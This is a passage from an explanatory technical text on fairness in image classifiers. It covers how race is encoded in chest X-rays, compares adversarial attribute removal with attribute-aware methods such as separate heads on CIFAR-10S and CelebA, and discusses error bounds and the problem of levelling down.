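People can see and name the cues in photographs, but nobody could see how the networks studied by Gichoya and colleagues recognised race in X-rays. The researchers tested the obvious possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65, while networks given the X-rays exceeded 0.95. For mammograms, breast density and age gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

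Next they tested whether models could still predict race from degraded images. Clipping the brightest pixels, which removes most of the information about bone density, left the AUROC for Black patients at about 0.95. Removing any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and in most cases models predicted race almost as well from a single square as from the whole image. Race remained predictable above chance at a resolution of four by four pixels. It was also predictable after a filter left only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

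Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate racial information in any image region, level of detail or known characteristic, so they concluded that making medical classifiers "colorblind" by removing it could be impossible. Their tests support the narrower claim that no single candidate explains the result, but they are weaker evidence against many small proxies acting together, a possibility the study leaves open.

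Later work has found some likely proxies for race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that race can be identified from just the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without their locations. It also cites the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine as a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently assigned to White or Asian patients, and attributes the classifier's success largely to non-biological differences between the two sets. This agrees with *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, where predictions of race from heart ultrasound did not transfer well between hospitals.

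The disagreement affects what removal could achieve. Differences in exposure or positioning are shortcuts, and a hospital could standardise them without losing any sign of disease. Differences spread through the anatomy would be much harder to separate from the signs a doctor needs. The evidence so far suggests that technical differences explain a substantial part of race prediction, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from anatomy.

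### Information that is present but unused

Proxies matter for fairness only if the task head uses them. Gichoya and colleagues found that race was predictable from a disease classifier's representation and warned that such classifiers might rely on race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe doesn't show whether the classifier uses race. Disease and race may be so entangled in the representation that predicting one partly predicts the other, or they may be as separable as colour and shape in the earlier example.

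Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, then examined the main directions in which its representations varied. Sex dominated the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, so a task head can predict disease without using sex or race.

Glocker and colleagues also checked whether unequal error rates came from the classifier or from the mix of patients in the test set. At a threshold where the classifier wrongly labelled 20% of all ill patients as healthy, it mislabelled 23% of ill Black patients in CheXpert. That rate fell to 20% when they redrew the test set so that racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. In the redrawn test set, however, the classifier still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients (72% of cases)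 than in White (78%) or Asian patients (80%). The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but they warn that visual inspection can miss weak connections. Their statistical tests did show some association between race and the classifier's outputs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether a disease classifier uses attribute information. They took representations from six ready-made encoders, subtracted the part of each that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, and retrained a simple classifier on the remainder. If the classifier had relied on that part, its AUROC should drop.

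| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Average drop in disease AUROC after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes to detect, but removing it caused the largest drop. Across 24 attributes, the strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patient records best predicted the size of the drop. How well a probe could detect the attribute added very little to that prediction. The X-rays all came from one hospital. The subtraction removed only linear information, so a more flexible classifier might still have used sex or race.

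*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds information about age, race and sex in classifiers that detect disease in X-rays and in images of eyes and skin, and links this encoding to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking whether fairness gets worse as a model encodes the attribute more strongly. This check gives better evidence that a model uses the attribute than a single probe score does, because it connects the encoded information to a difference in how the model treats people.

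### Removing one cue leaves the others

Covering the face is the simplest way to hide gender in a photograph, but in COCO it lowers the AUROC for gender only from 0.93 to 0.92. Wang and colleagues compared this and other kinds of covering with adversarial removal. The table shows their COCO results, with accuracy measured by F1, which combines the share of objects the classifier finds with the share of its predictions that are right.

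| Method | Model leakage | Bias amplification (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Face blacked out | 69.5% | 9.3 | 51.8 |
| Person blurred | 68.2% | 8.2 | 50.3 |
| Person's exact shape blacked out | 65.7% | 6.0 | 48.7 |
| Rectangle over the person | 64.0% | 5.3 | 41.8 |
| Adversarial removal from the image | 68.5% | 8.0 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial removal from the final convolutional layer | 64.9% | 4.6 | 52.5 |

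Covering more of the person hid more about gender, but it also hid the objects people held or wore. Adversarial removal inside the network, which can weaken many cues a little instead of deleting one region entirely, struck a much better balance between reducing bias and preserving accuracy. It cut bias amplification by just over half while lowering F1 by 1.2 points, and on imSitu by about two-thirds while lowering F1 by 2.3 points.

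The attacker still guessed gender correctly for 64.9% of the COCO pictures. Most of the leakage above 50% came from the task itself, since an equally accurate classifier whose mistakes were random would leak about 60%. Combining adversarial removal with balanced data reduced leakage to 54.9%, but F1 fell to 39.0. Balancing caused most of the drop in F1 because it discarded 73% of the training pictures.

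The version that works on the image makes visible what an adversary tries to hide, because it learns a mask that covers revealing pixels. In the examples that Wang and colleagues published, the mask often covers faces and clothing. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* repeated the procedure on COCO and found that 76.8% of the removed pixels belonged to the background and 23.2% to people. On average, the mask covered about a fifth of the background. People occupy a small part of most photographs, so a random mask would also have removed mostly background, and the count doesn't show that the adversary removed background disproportionately. It does show that hiding gender meant deleting a substantial part of the scene that an object classifier needs.

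Cues to a sensitive attribute are easier to remove when they lie outside the part of the image needed for the task. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks that predicted race from heart scans relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and cropping the scans tightly around it reduced their accuracy almost to chance. Training networks on the cropped scans to trace the heart's outline reduced but did not eliminate bias between Black and White patients.

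## What happened when blind classifiers were tested against attribute-aware ones?

The COCO experiments compared adversarial removal mainly with cruder ways of hiding gender, such as blacking people out. Attribute-aware methods, which use the sensitive attribute to correct a bias, are a more demanding comparison. By 2020 researchers had published methods of both kinds but had tested them on different data and under different conditions. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, a group at Princeton University compared them directly, apparently for the first time.

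### A data set with a built-in bias

The Princeton researchers started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships. They converted about half of the pictures to greyscale, making five classes 95% colour and 5% greyscale, and the other five the reverse. Each mostly greyscale class has only 250 colour pictures among its 5,000 training pictures. In this data set, called CIFAR-10S (the S stands for "skewed"), whether a picture is in colour or greyscale serves as the sensitive attribute.

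The test set contains every test picture twice, once in each format. Format therefore gives no information about the class, and a classifier that has learned to rely on it will make mistakes. This is why the researchers use average accuracy on the test set as their main measure of bias. Accuracy can also fall for another reason, however, if a method damages the features that distinguish the classes. A second measure, the bias score, helps to separate the two:

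bias score = (1/C) · Σ [max(grey_c, colour_c) / (grey_c + colour_c)] − 0.5

Here C is the number of classes, and grey_c and colour_c are the numbers of greyscale and colour test pictures that the classifier assigns to class c. If it labels 600 colour pictures and 400 greyscale ones as ships, the ship class contributes 0.1. The score is 0 if every class receives equal numbers of both and 0.5 if each class receives pictures of only one format.

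After standard training on CIFAR-10S, a ResNet-18, a common type of network, labelled 89.0% of the colour test pictures correctly. The same type of network labelled 93.0% of those pictures correctly after training only on greyscale versions of the training pictures. The first network did worse even though colour pictures contain all the information in their greyscale copies and more. It had learned the dataset's bias, which is that colour pictures usually belong to five of the ten classes, and it predicted those classes too often.

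### Less accurate and more biased

The researchers trained two blind classifiers, one with the confusion loss and one with gradient reversal and projection. They compared these with standard training, with oversampling (showing the network the rare pictures more often) and with several attribute-aware classifiers. Each result is the average of five training runs.

| Method | Bias score | Accuracy, colour | Accuracy, greyscale | Average accuracy |
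|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.074 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| Oversampling | 0.066 | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 0.101 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial, reversal and projection | 0.094 | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Joint classifier, corrected | 0.040 | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Separate heads, scores added | 0.004 | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |

Both adversarial classifiers were more than four percentage points less accurate than the standard one, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. They also had higher bias scores. The classifier with separate heads had the highest accuracy and the lowest bias score, and it made about 30% fewer mistakes than the standard one.

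The researchers plotted the representations in two dimensions to find out what had gone wrong. Adversarial training had mixed colour and greyscale pictures together, as intended, but it had also blurred the boundaries between the object classes.

They then trained a network only on colour pictures, so it could not learn to associate format with class. A linear probe on this network's representations could still distinguish colour from greyscale pictures 82% of the time. Learning to recognise objects apparently produces features that reveal the format, even without a bias in the data, and the researchers inferred that suppressing these features would harm recognition. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the task head may not use the information a probe detects, and the network trained on greyscale pictures did well without any colour information.

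The adversarial networks also trained for 500 passes through the data with one optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), while the others by default trained for 200 passes with another. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, found that the choice of optimiser affects both accuracy and fairness, so the difference in optimisers may account for part of the gap.

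### Correcting a joint classifier for the training frequencies

The Princeton researchers called the alternative to blindness "fairness through awareness", a phrase they took from Dwork and colleagues. They used it more loosely than Dwork's group did, for any method that first represents the attribute explicitly and then corrects for it.

The researchers' first attribute-aware method trains a single classifier to predict class and format together. CIFAR-10S has ten classes and two formats, so this classifier has 20 outputs, such as "colour cat" and "greyscale cat". They call this domain-discriminative training, using "domain" to mean a group.

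The outputs still reflect the bias in the training data, so the method applies a correction for prior shift, meaning a change in how common each combination of class and format is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a combination given a picture depends on two things: how likely that combination is to produce such a picture, and how common the combination is. The method assumes that only the second differs between training and use. A colour cat looks the same in both, but colour cats may be rare in one and common in the other. This gives

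P_test(y, d | x) ∝ P_train(y, d | x) · P_test(y, d) / P_train(y, d)

where x is the picture, y the class and d the format. In the CIFAR-10S test set all 20 combinations are equally common, so P_test(y, d) is a constant. The correction then amounts to dividing each output by the combination's share of the training data.

Suppose a classifier is trained on dogs mostly in colour and cats mostly in greyscale, and is then given a colour picture of a cat.

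| | Colour dog | Colour cat |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the training pictures | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Output divided by share | 8.4 | 40 |
| Corrected probability | 17% | 83% |

The correction changes the classifier's prediction from "dog" to "cat", because an output of 20% for something so rare in training is strong evidence. Finally, the method adds the two formats' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

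The joint classifier outperformed standard training only with the correction, which raised its accuracy from 87.3% to 90.3%. Its extra outputs do not explain the gain. Averaging the predictions of two standard networks gave 89.6%, and reaching 90.0% took five networks, with about five times as many weights in total.

The researchers also tried an older correction, *Reducing Bias Amplification*, which adjusts the predictions for a whole collection of pictures until they match a target distribution. It reached only 88.6%, and it needs the whole collection before it can label any picture.

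Prior-shift correction is appropriate when an association in the training data will disappear once the classifier is in use. If the combinations are as common in use as they were in training, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the correction changes nothing. In the invented clinic, the illness really is three times as common in group 1, so a developer who assumed equal frequencies would introduce an error.

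### Separate heads on a shared encoder

A joint classifier has to learn to tell a colour cat from a greyscale cat, which is irrelevant to the task. Training also penalises it for splitting its probability between the two, even though both are cats. Two entirely separate classifiers would avoid this, but each would learn from only half of the pictures.

The best method in the comparison, domain-independent training, is a compromise between the two. It uses one shared encoder with two task heads, each with ten outputs. During training, each picture updates the encoder and the head for its own format, colour or greyscale, so neither head has to distinguish the formats.

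The obvious way to use the result is to send each picture to the head for its own format. This gave only 88.9%, because each head has learned a skewed set of classes. The colour head, for example, saw few cats if cats were mostly in greyscale. The better way is to run every picture through both heads and add up their scores for each class:

ŷ = the class y with the highest value of s(y, colour, x) + s(y, greyscale, x)

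Here s is the head's raw score, before it is converted to a probability. Suppose the colour head scores a picture of a cat 3.0 for "dog" and 2.0 for "cat", while the greyscale head scores it 1.0 and 2.5. The colour head alone would choose "dog", but the totals are 4.0 for "dog" and 4.5 for "cat", so the classifier chooses "cat". The heads have opposite biases, and adding their scores largely cancels those biases. The researchers preferred raw scores because probabilities from separately trained heads are often not comparable.

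With this rule, accuracy reached 92.0% and the bias score fell almost to zero. Like a blind classifier, a classifier that uses this rule needs attribute labels only for training, so it can make predictions without information about the picture's format.

Separate heads did not fully solve the problem. Their accuracy on colour pictures was 92.4%, still slightly below the 93.0% of the network trained only on greyscale. A network trained entirely on colour pictures reached 95.1%, so the classifier with separate heads was not making full use of the colour information.

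### Differences other than colour

Separate heads outperformed standard training at every degree of skew that the Princeton researchers tried, and the advantage grew with the skew. The researchers also tested four versions in which the second group, instead of being greyscale, consisted of pictures cropped to their centre, pictures at half resolution, pictures at a quarter of their resolution, or ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. The table shows average accuracy.

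| Method | Cropped | Half resolution | Quarter resolution | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.2% | 85.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Oversampling | 90.1% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| Joint classifier, corrected | 91.6% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 81.5% |
| Separate heads, scores added | 93.0% | 90.2% | 79.9% | 83.5% |

The ImageNet version is the most realistic because the two sources differ only subtly. The adversarial classifiers scored 74.1% and 73.1% on it, again well below the score from standard training.

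Oversampling was less accurate than standard training on three of the four versions of CIFAR-10S because it repeats the same few rare pictures, which the network memorises. It helped slightly on the original version, but only because the researchers randomly cropped and flipped the pictures during training. Without cropping and flipping, its accuracy dropped from 89.1% to 79.2%.

### Gender in photographs of faces

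The researchers then used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "bald", and treated gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained networks on 39 labels and evaluated them on the 34 that had enough examples. On average, 80% of the people with a given label were of one gender.

The researchers measured performance with mean average precision (mAP). For each label, the classifier ranks the photographs by score, and average precision is high if the photographs with that label come near the top. mAP is the mean of these values over all labels. To remove the gender imbalance from the test, the researchers weighted the photographs. If 80 women and 20 men have a label, each of those women counts as 0.625 and each of those men as 2.5, so each gender totals 50.

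They also measured bias amplification, which here has a different definition from the leakage-based measure that Wang and colleagues used on COCO. For a label more common among women, it is

P_w / (P_w + P_m) − N_w / (N_w + N_m)

where P_w and P_m are the numbers of women and men to whom the classifier gives the label, and N_w and N_m are the numbers who really have it. If women make up 80% of the people with the label and 81% of those who receive it, the value is 0.01. For labels more common among men, the men's numbers go on top.

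| Method | mAP | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Joint classifier, uncorrected | 73.8 | 0.007 |
| Separate heads, scores added | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 | −0.061 |

Adversarial training again came last, and this time all the networks in the table used the same optimiser. The joint classifier lost its advantage because a photograph can have several labels at once, so its outputs were not shares of a single total and the researchers did not apply the prior-shift correction.

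Separate heads beat standard training on 24 of the 34 labels, including every label for which at least 80% of the positive examples came from one gender. Where the skew was mild, splitting the examples between two heads could hurt performance more than it helped. Oversampling performed best. The researchers attribute its success to CelebA's size and milder skew, which leave the network with more distinct examples of the rarer gender.

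The accuracy figures deserve more weight than the bias figures. A perfect classifier has a bias amplification of zero, so a value of −0.061 means that the predictions were less skewed by gender than the true labels, not that they were more accurate. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) describes further problems with this type of measure, although Russakovsky had also worked on the Princeton comparison. One problem is that the measure ignores how many women and men a collection contains. In COCO, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men, so the measure counts ovens as associated with men, but men make up about 71% of all the people pictured and so are under-represented near ovens.

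Bias amplification also depends on the threshold above which a score counts as a positive prediction. On COCO, Wang and Russakovsky reduced it from 0.040 to 0.001 by adjusting the threshold of a gender predictor. The difference between standard and adversarial training on CelebA was only 0.009 and, unlike the CIFAR-10S results, was not averaged over several runs. The 2.8-point gap in mean average precision is better evidence because that metric does not depend on a threshold.

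### Results from other groups

*Bias Mimicking* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2022) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10S and three tasks with faces. Two involved predicting gender from UTKFace photographs, with age or race as the sensitive attribute, and the third involved recognising blond hair in CelebA. The table shows accuracy on the under-represented combinations, such as men with blond hair, where a biased classifier does worst.

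| Task (sensitive attribute) | Standard training | Adversarial | Oversampling | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class (format) | 82.8% | 72.0% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
| Gender (age) | 47.1% | 44.1% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Gender (race) | 80.8% | 77.1% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 66.3% | 66.3% | 80.1% | 86.1% |

Separate heads always beat standard training, but adversarial training never did. Qraitem and colleagues' own method did better still, averaging 87.0% on these combinations compared with 81.9% for separate heads. Their method is also attribute-aware, since it selects training pictures so that every class has the same mix of groups.

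Results are more mixed when training data is scarce. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri, 2021) kept only 5% of the CIFAR-10S training pictures, which left about a dozen rare ones in each class. Accuracy fell to 41.6% with standard training and 42.6% with both adversarial methods, a difference within the variation between runs. Separate heads reached 58.8%. On a similarly reduced CelebA, adversarial training again did much worse than standard training (56.8 against 65.3 mAP), while separate heads were barely ahead at 65.7. Adversarial training therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but it brought no clear benefit in these experiments.

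### Was it a fair test of blindness?

The adversarial classifiers in the Princeton comparison were not blind. A linear probe could identify a picture's format from the representation 99.0% of the time before adversarial training and 78.2% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the training had worked, but much of the information remained, and a more flexible probe might have found more. The CIFAR-10S results therefore show that partial removal failed, but not what complete removal would have done.

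On CelebA, the standard for removing gender information was even lower. An adversarial network passed if a gender classifier's accuracy on its representation fell by at least 1%, and the researchers chose the passing network with the highest mAP.

CIFAR-10S is also an especially hard case for an adversary that aims at marginal invariance, because a picture's class predicts its format with 95% accuracy in the training data. Knowing the class removes 0.49 of the 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the format, compared with 0.03 in the clinic. As the study describes them, neither adversary received the true class, so both penalised the encoder for correct classification. This would explain the blurred class boundaries in the plots.

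A developer could make a classifier blind to format by converting every picture to greyscale, both in training and in use. The classifier would then treat the two copies of each test picture identically, so its bias score would be exactly zero. It would probably lose little accuracy, because the network trained on greyscale pictures reached 93.0% on the colour ones even without converting them, more than any method in the comparison. Yet a marginal adversary, which has no access to the true class, would still have penalised this network, while an adversary that had the class would have penalised it very little. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using marginal adversaries on heavily skewed data than against blindness itself.

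No such conversion exists for gender or race in a photograph. The Princeton researchers acknowledged that their analogy "wears thin", because gender is not strictly binary, is harder to recognise than colour, and changes a picture in far more complex ways. Adversarial training also did not help in the face experiments, which are closer to the problem blindness is meant to solve. The case for separate heads is weaker outside these benchmarks. Tan and colleagues warn that artificial correlations may be easier to correct than real differences between groups. In their comparison, separate heads were less accurate than carefully tuned standard training on six of seven data sets.

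## Why can removing the attribute cost accuracy, and who bears the cost?

Better training might have recovered some of the accuracy that the adversarial classifiers lost on CIFAR-10S and CelebA. But when groups differ in prevalence, a perfectly blind representation makes some errors unavoidable. It leads to the same rate of positive predictions in every group, and a single rate cannot match two different prevalences.

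### The minimum number of errors

Let π₁ and π₂ be the prevalences in the two groups, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates, the shares of each group that the classifier labels wrongly. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

The proof is short. Call the shared rate of positive predictions q. In either group, false alarms push q above the prevalence and missed cases pull it below. If false alarms make up a share f of the group and missed cases a share m, then q = π + f − m. The distance between q and π is therefore |f − m|, which cannot exceed f + m, the group's error rate. This gives

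e₁ ≥ |π₁ − q| and e₂ ≥ |q − π₂|

The distances from π₁ to q and from q to π₂ add up to at least |π₁ − π₂|, because going through q can't be shorter than going directly.

The argument applies to every classifier with equal positive rates, regardless of the network, the training method, the amount of data or whether the representation is blind. It also implies that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the prevalence gap.

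Partial removal relaxes the bound. Zhao and Gordon showed that if a demographic parity gap Δ remains, the errors need only satisfy

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂| − Δ

Δ is never larger than the optimal adversary's score, so that score limits how far Δ can lower the bound. In the clinic, where the prevalences are 30% and 10%, if an encoder holds the optimal adversary's score to 0.05, the error rates must add up to at least 0.15.

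McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, studied a related loss by comparing two decision-makers with the same goals for accuracy and fairness, one working from a cleaned representation and the other trusted with the original data. The first can never balance accuracy and fairness better than the second, because cleaning only removes options. They called the difference the cost of mistrust. In an example from McNamara (2019), *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, cleaning makes two types of people indistinguishable. This doesn't affect the balance if the trusted decision-maker would have treated both types alike, but otherwise it can worsen it.

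### What the bound leaves unexplained

Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In these records, 31% of men and 11% of women earned that much, a gap of 19.7 percentage points. The table shows the effect of giving the adversary more weight. The error rates for each gender are calculated from the sums and differences that Zhao and Gordon published.

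| Adversary's weight | Parity gap | Error rate, men | Error rate, women | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 20% | 8% | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 20% | 9% | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 20% | 9% | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 24% | 12% | 0.360 |

Raising the adversary's weight to 5 closed most of the parity gap with a small loss of accuracy. Raising it to 50 barely narrowed the gap further but caused many more errors for both men and women.

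These results are consistent with the bound, but the bound does not explain them. The standard network's error rates already added up to 0.275, above the required minimum of 0.197, so equalizing positive rates did not have to add errors. The extra errors must have come from how the adversary equalized the rates or from features it destroyed in the process. The lower bound rules out a perfect classifier with equal positive rates, but it does not determine how much accuracy an imperfect one will lose.

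Zhao and Gordon also had a more favourable result, that making the groups' representations alike brings their error rates together if labels contain no noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. In the census experiment, however, the difference between the error rates fell only from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 at the highest adversary weight.

### Dividing the errors in the clinic

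Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in group 1 and 100 of the 1,000 people in group 2 are ill, but the clinic flags 200 people in each group. Then at least 100 ill people in group 1 are not flagged, and at least 100 healthy people in group 2 are. Each group's error rate is therefore at least 10%, and the two rates add up to the minimum of 20% if the classifier makes no other mistakes.

Other equal rates divide the errors differently. The table assumes that the classifier makes as few mistakes as each rate allows.

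| Flagged in each group | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 2 | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 missed | 100 missed | 0.40 |
| 100 | 200 missed | none | 0.20 |
| 200 | 100 missed | 100 false alarms | 0.20 |
| 300 | none | 200 false alarms | 0.20 |
| 400 | 100 false alarms | 300 false alarms | 0.40 |

Any rate from 10% to 30% meets the bound exactly, so the bound alone does not determine which group bears the loss of accuracy. Either group could bear all of it.

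In practice, the sizes of the groups probably determine which one bears the cost. As Zhao and Gordon point out, the bound weights both groups equally, whereas average error mostly reflects the larger group. Suppose the clinic has 100 patients from group 1 and 1,900 from group 2, with the same prevalences as before. Flagging 10% of each group causes 20 errors, all missed illnesses in group 1. Flagging 30% causes 380 errors, all false alarms in group 2. A developer who wants the most accurate classifier with equal flagging rates will choose 10%. That classifier is 99% accurate, but it misses two-thirds of the ill patients in group 1.

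A clinic might well prefer 380 unnecessary follow-up tests to 20 missed illnesses. Average accuracy does not reflect that preference, because it weights both kinds of error equally.

### A cost without a difference in prevalence

Removal can also reduce accuracy when prevalences are equal and the bound is zero. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, half of them ill, and the only useful information in a scan is a sign that no healthy person has. The sign appears in 80% of ill people in group 1 but only 40% of ill people in group 2, perhaps because the disease looks different in group 2.

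| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 500 |
| Ill patients with the sign | 400 | 200 |
| Accuracy if the classifier flags everyone with the sign | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy after discarding half of group 1's signs | 70% | 70% |

Two-thirds of the people with the sign belong to group 1, so the sign carries information about group membership, and an adversary would push the encoder to weaken it. If the encoder discards the sign in half of the group 1 patients who have it, 200 people in each group still show it, and the adversary can predict group no better than chance. The classifier is now blind and equally accurate for both groups, but it misses 200 more ill people in group 1 without benefiting anyone in group 2.

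An adversary given the true label would not prevent this. It requires the sign to be equally common among ill people in both groups, and discarding half of group 1's signs is the most accurate way to achieve that with the information in these scans. An adversary without the label also allows flags to be added in group 2. Flagging 200 randomly chosen group 2 patients who lack the sign would find about 75 more ill people and cause about 125 false alarms. Group 2's accuracy would fall to 65%, but the average over both groups would be 77.5% instead of 70%.

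Discarding the signs is a form of levelling down, making groups equal by worsening results for some or all of them without improving any. Even when prevalence is equal, groups can be made equal without levelling down. For example, a clearer scan that showed the sign in 80% of ill people in both groups would give 90% accuracy for each group. But an encoder cannot add information that a scan lacks, and *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that removal cannot be both effective and harmless when test data come from the same distribution as training data.

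### Worse results for both genders

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in face images. They used CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and averaged results over 13 labels, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", that an earlier study had judged to be of similar quality for men and women. All but one of the fairness methods used a ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as the one in the Princeton comparison. Some methods trained one network for all labels and others trained one per label, so the two groups need separate baselines.

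Most earlier studies reported overall accuracy and the gap between groups. Zietlow and colleagues instead reported separate results for the groups with the higher and lower values. The table shows some of these results.

| Method | Accuracy, higher group | Accuracy, lower group | True-positive rate, higher group | True-positive rate, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One network for all labels** | | | | |
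| Standard training | 93.7% | 89.5% | 72.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 93.2% | 88.1% | 59.6% | 40.7% |
| Separate heads | 93.0% | 88.9% | 75.6% | 66.1% |
| **One network per label** | | | | |
| Standard training | 94.5% | 90.1% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Fairness penalty | 94.4% | 87.9% | 56.1% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive synthetic images | 94.4% | 90.4% | 74.1% | 59.8% |

The only adversarial method they tested was the confusion loss of Alvi and colleagues. It lowered accuracy and true-positive rates for both groups. Levelling down at least produces equality, but here the gap between the groups' true-positive rates grew from 15.2 to 18.9 points.

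The fairness penalty is a clearer case of levelling down. It adds a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between the two groups' average scores, counting only people who really have the label. The gap in true-positive rates shrank from 12.5 to 3.8 points, but the true-positive rate fell by 18 points in one group and 9 in the other. Reporting only the gap would have made the penalty look like a success.

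Separate heads are harder to judge because they reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points in each group but raised the true-positive rate in both, by 9 points in the group where that rate was lower. Whether they levelled down depends on whether missed positives matter more than false alarms. Zietlow and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy in the worse-off group, because a classifier can get a high true-positive rate by predicting "yes" too often.

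They attribute the general pattern to the capacity of modern networks. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so it makes almost no errors in any group and already satisfies a criterion such as equalized odds on those images. The unfairness appears only on new images, where the network generalises better for one group than for the other. A fairness term computed on training images provides little information about that difference. It can still narrow the gap by making the network worse, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates in every group.

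This explanation fits the fairness penalty better than the adversary. An adversary's loss does not fall to zero when the task head labels every training image correctly, because the representation can still reveal gender. The adversarial results may instead reflect the removal of useful features, but the experiment did not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Raising the worse-off group

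Zietlow and colleagues' main remedy is more varied training data. When the dataset isn't a fixed benchmark, they recommend collecting more real images of whichever group has the highest error. For CelebA, they generated images instead. Their method, g-SMOTE, takes a photograph and several similar ones with the same label, blends them inside an image generator, and gives the new face that label. An adaptive version repeatedly checks which group the classifier does worst on, using images kept out of training, and generates more examples of that group.

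This was the only approach they tested that raised accuracy in the worse-off group. The increase was small, from 90.1% to 90.4%, and the group's true-positive rate fell by 1.6 points. The gain was larger when they divided people by both gender and true label, which gave four groups for each label. With the full training set, accuracy in the worst of these groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, so the classifier became less accurate for some people.

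### The case against equality by levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is rarely justified. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers could first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this reasonable because it catches more cancers, even though it causes false alarms. If the developers could not close the remaining gap without an unacceptable number of false alarms, they could still equalise the groups by levelling down, which would mean reclassifying some white patients as low-risk. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

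Many fairness methods improve results for the worse-off group and worsen them for the better-off group, because they search for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness criterion. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so these methods add flags for uncertain cases in one group and remove them in the other. Closing the gap between groups only by improving the worse-off group's results would require changing predictions of which the classifier is more confident. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern of changes to both groups in two widely used fairness toolkits, on tabular data. They consider methods that may worsen results for every group, as in the CelebA study, even more troubling.

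Their first objection is the direct harm to patients. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is good in itself, whatever its effect on people's welfare. A strict egalitarian must say that a world where everyone is equally badly off is better in one respect than an unequal world where everyone is better off. Most egalitarians also value welfare, and people with other views think the worst off should have priority or that everyone should have enough, but levelling down that helps no one serves none of these aims.

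They also object to what levelling down communicates. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The closure left Black and white residents with the same access, but it still expressed contempt for Black residents. This objection depends on motive and social meaning, so it applies less clearly to an encoder that discards features automatically. Their remaining objection is that a developer who has closed the measured gap may stop looking for better data or equipment that would help the disadvantaged group, and this does apply to such an encoder.

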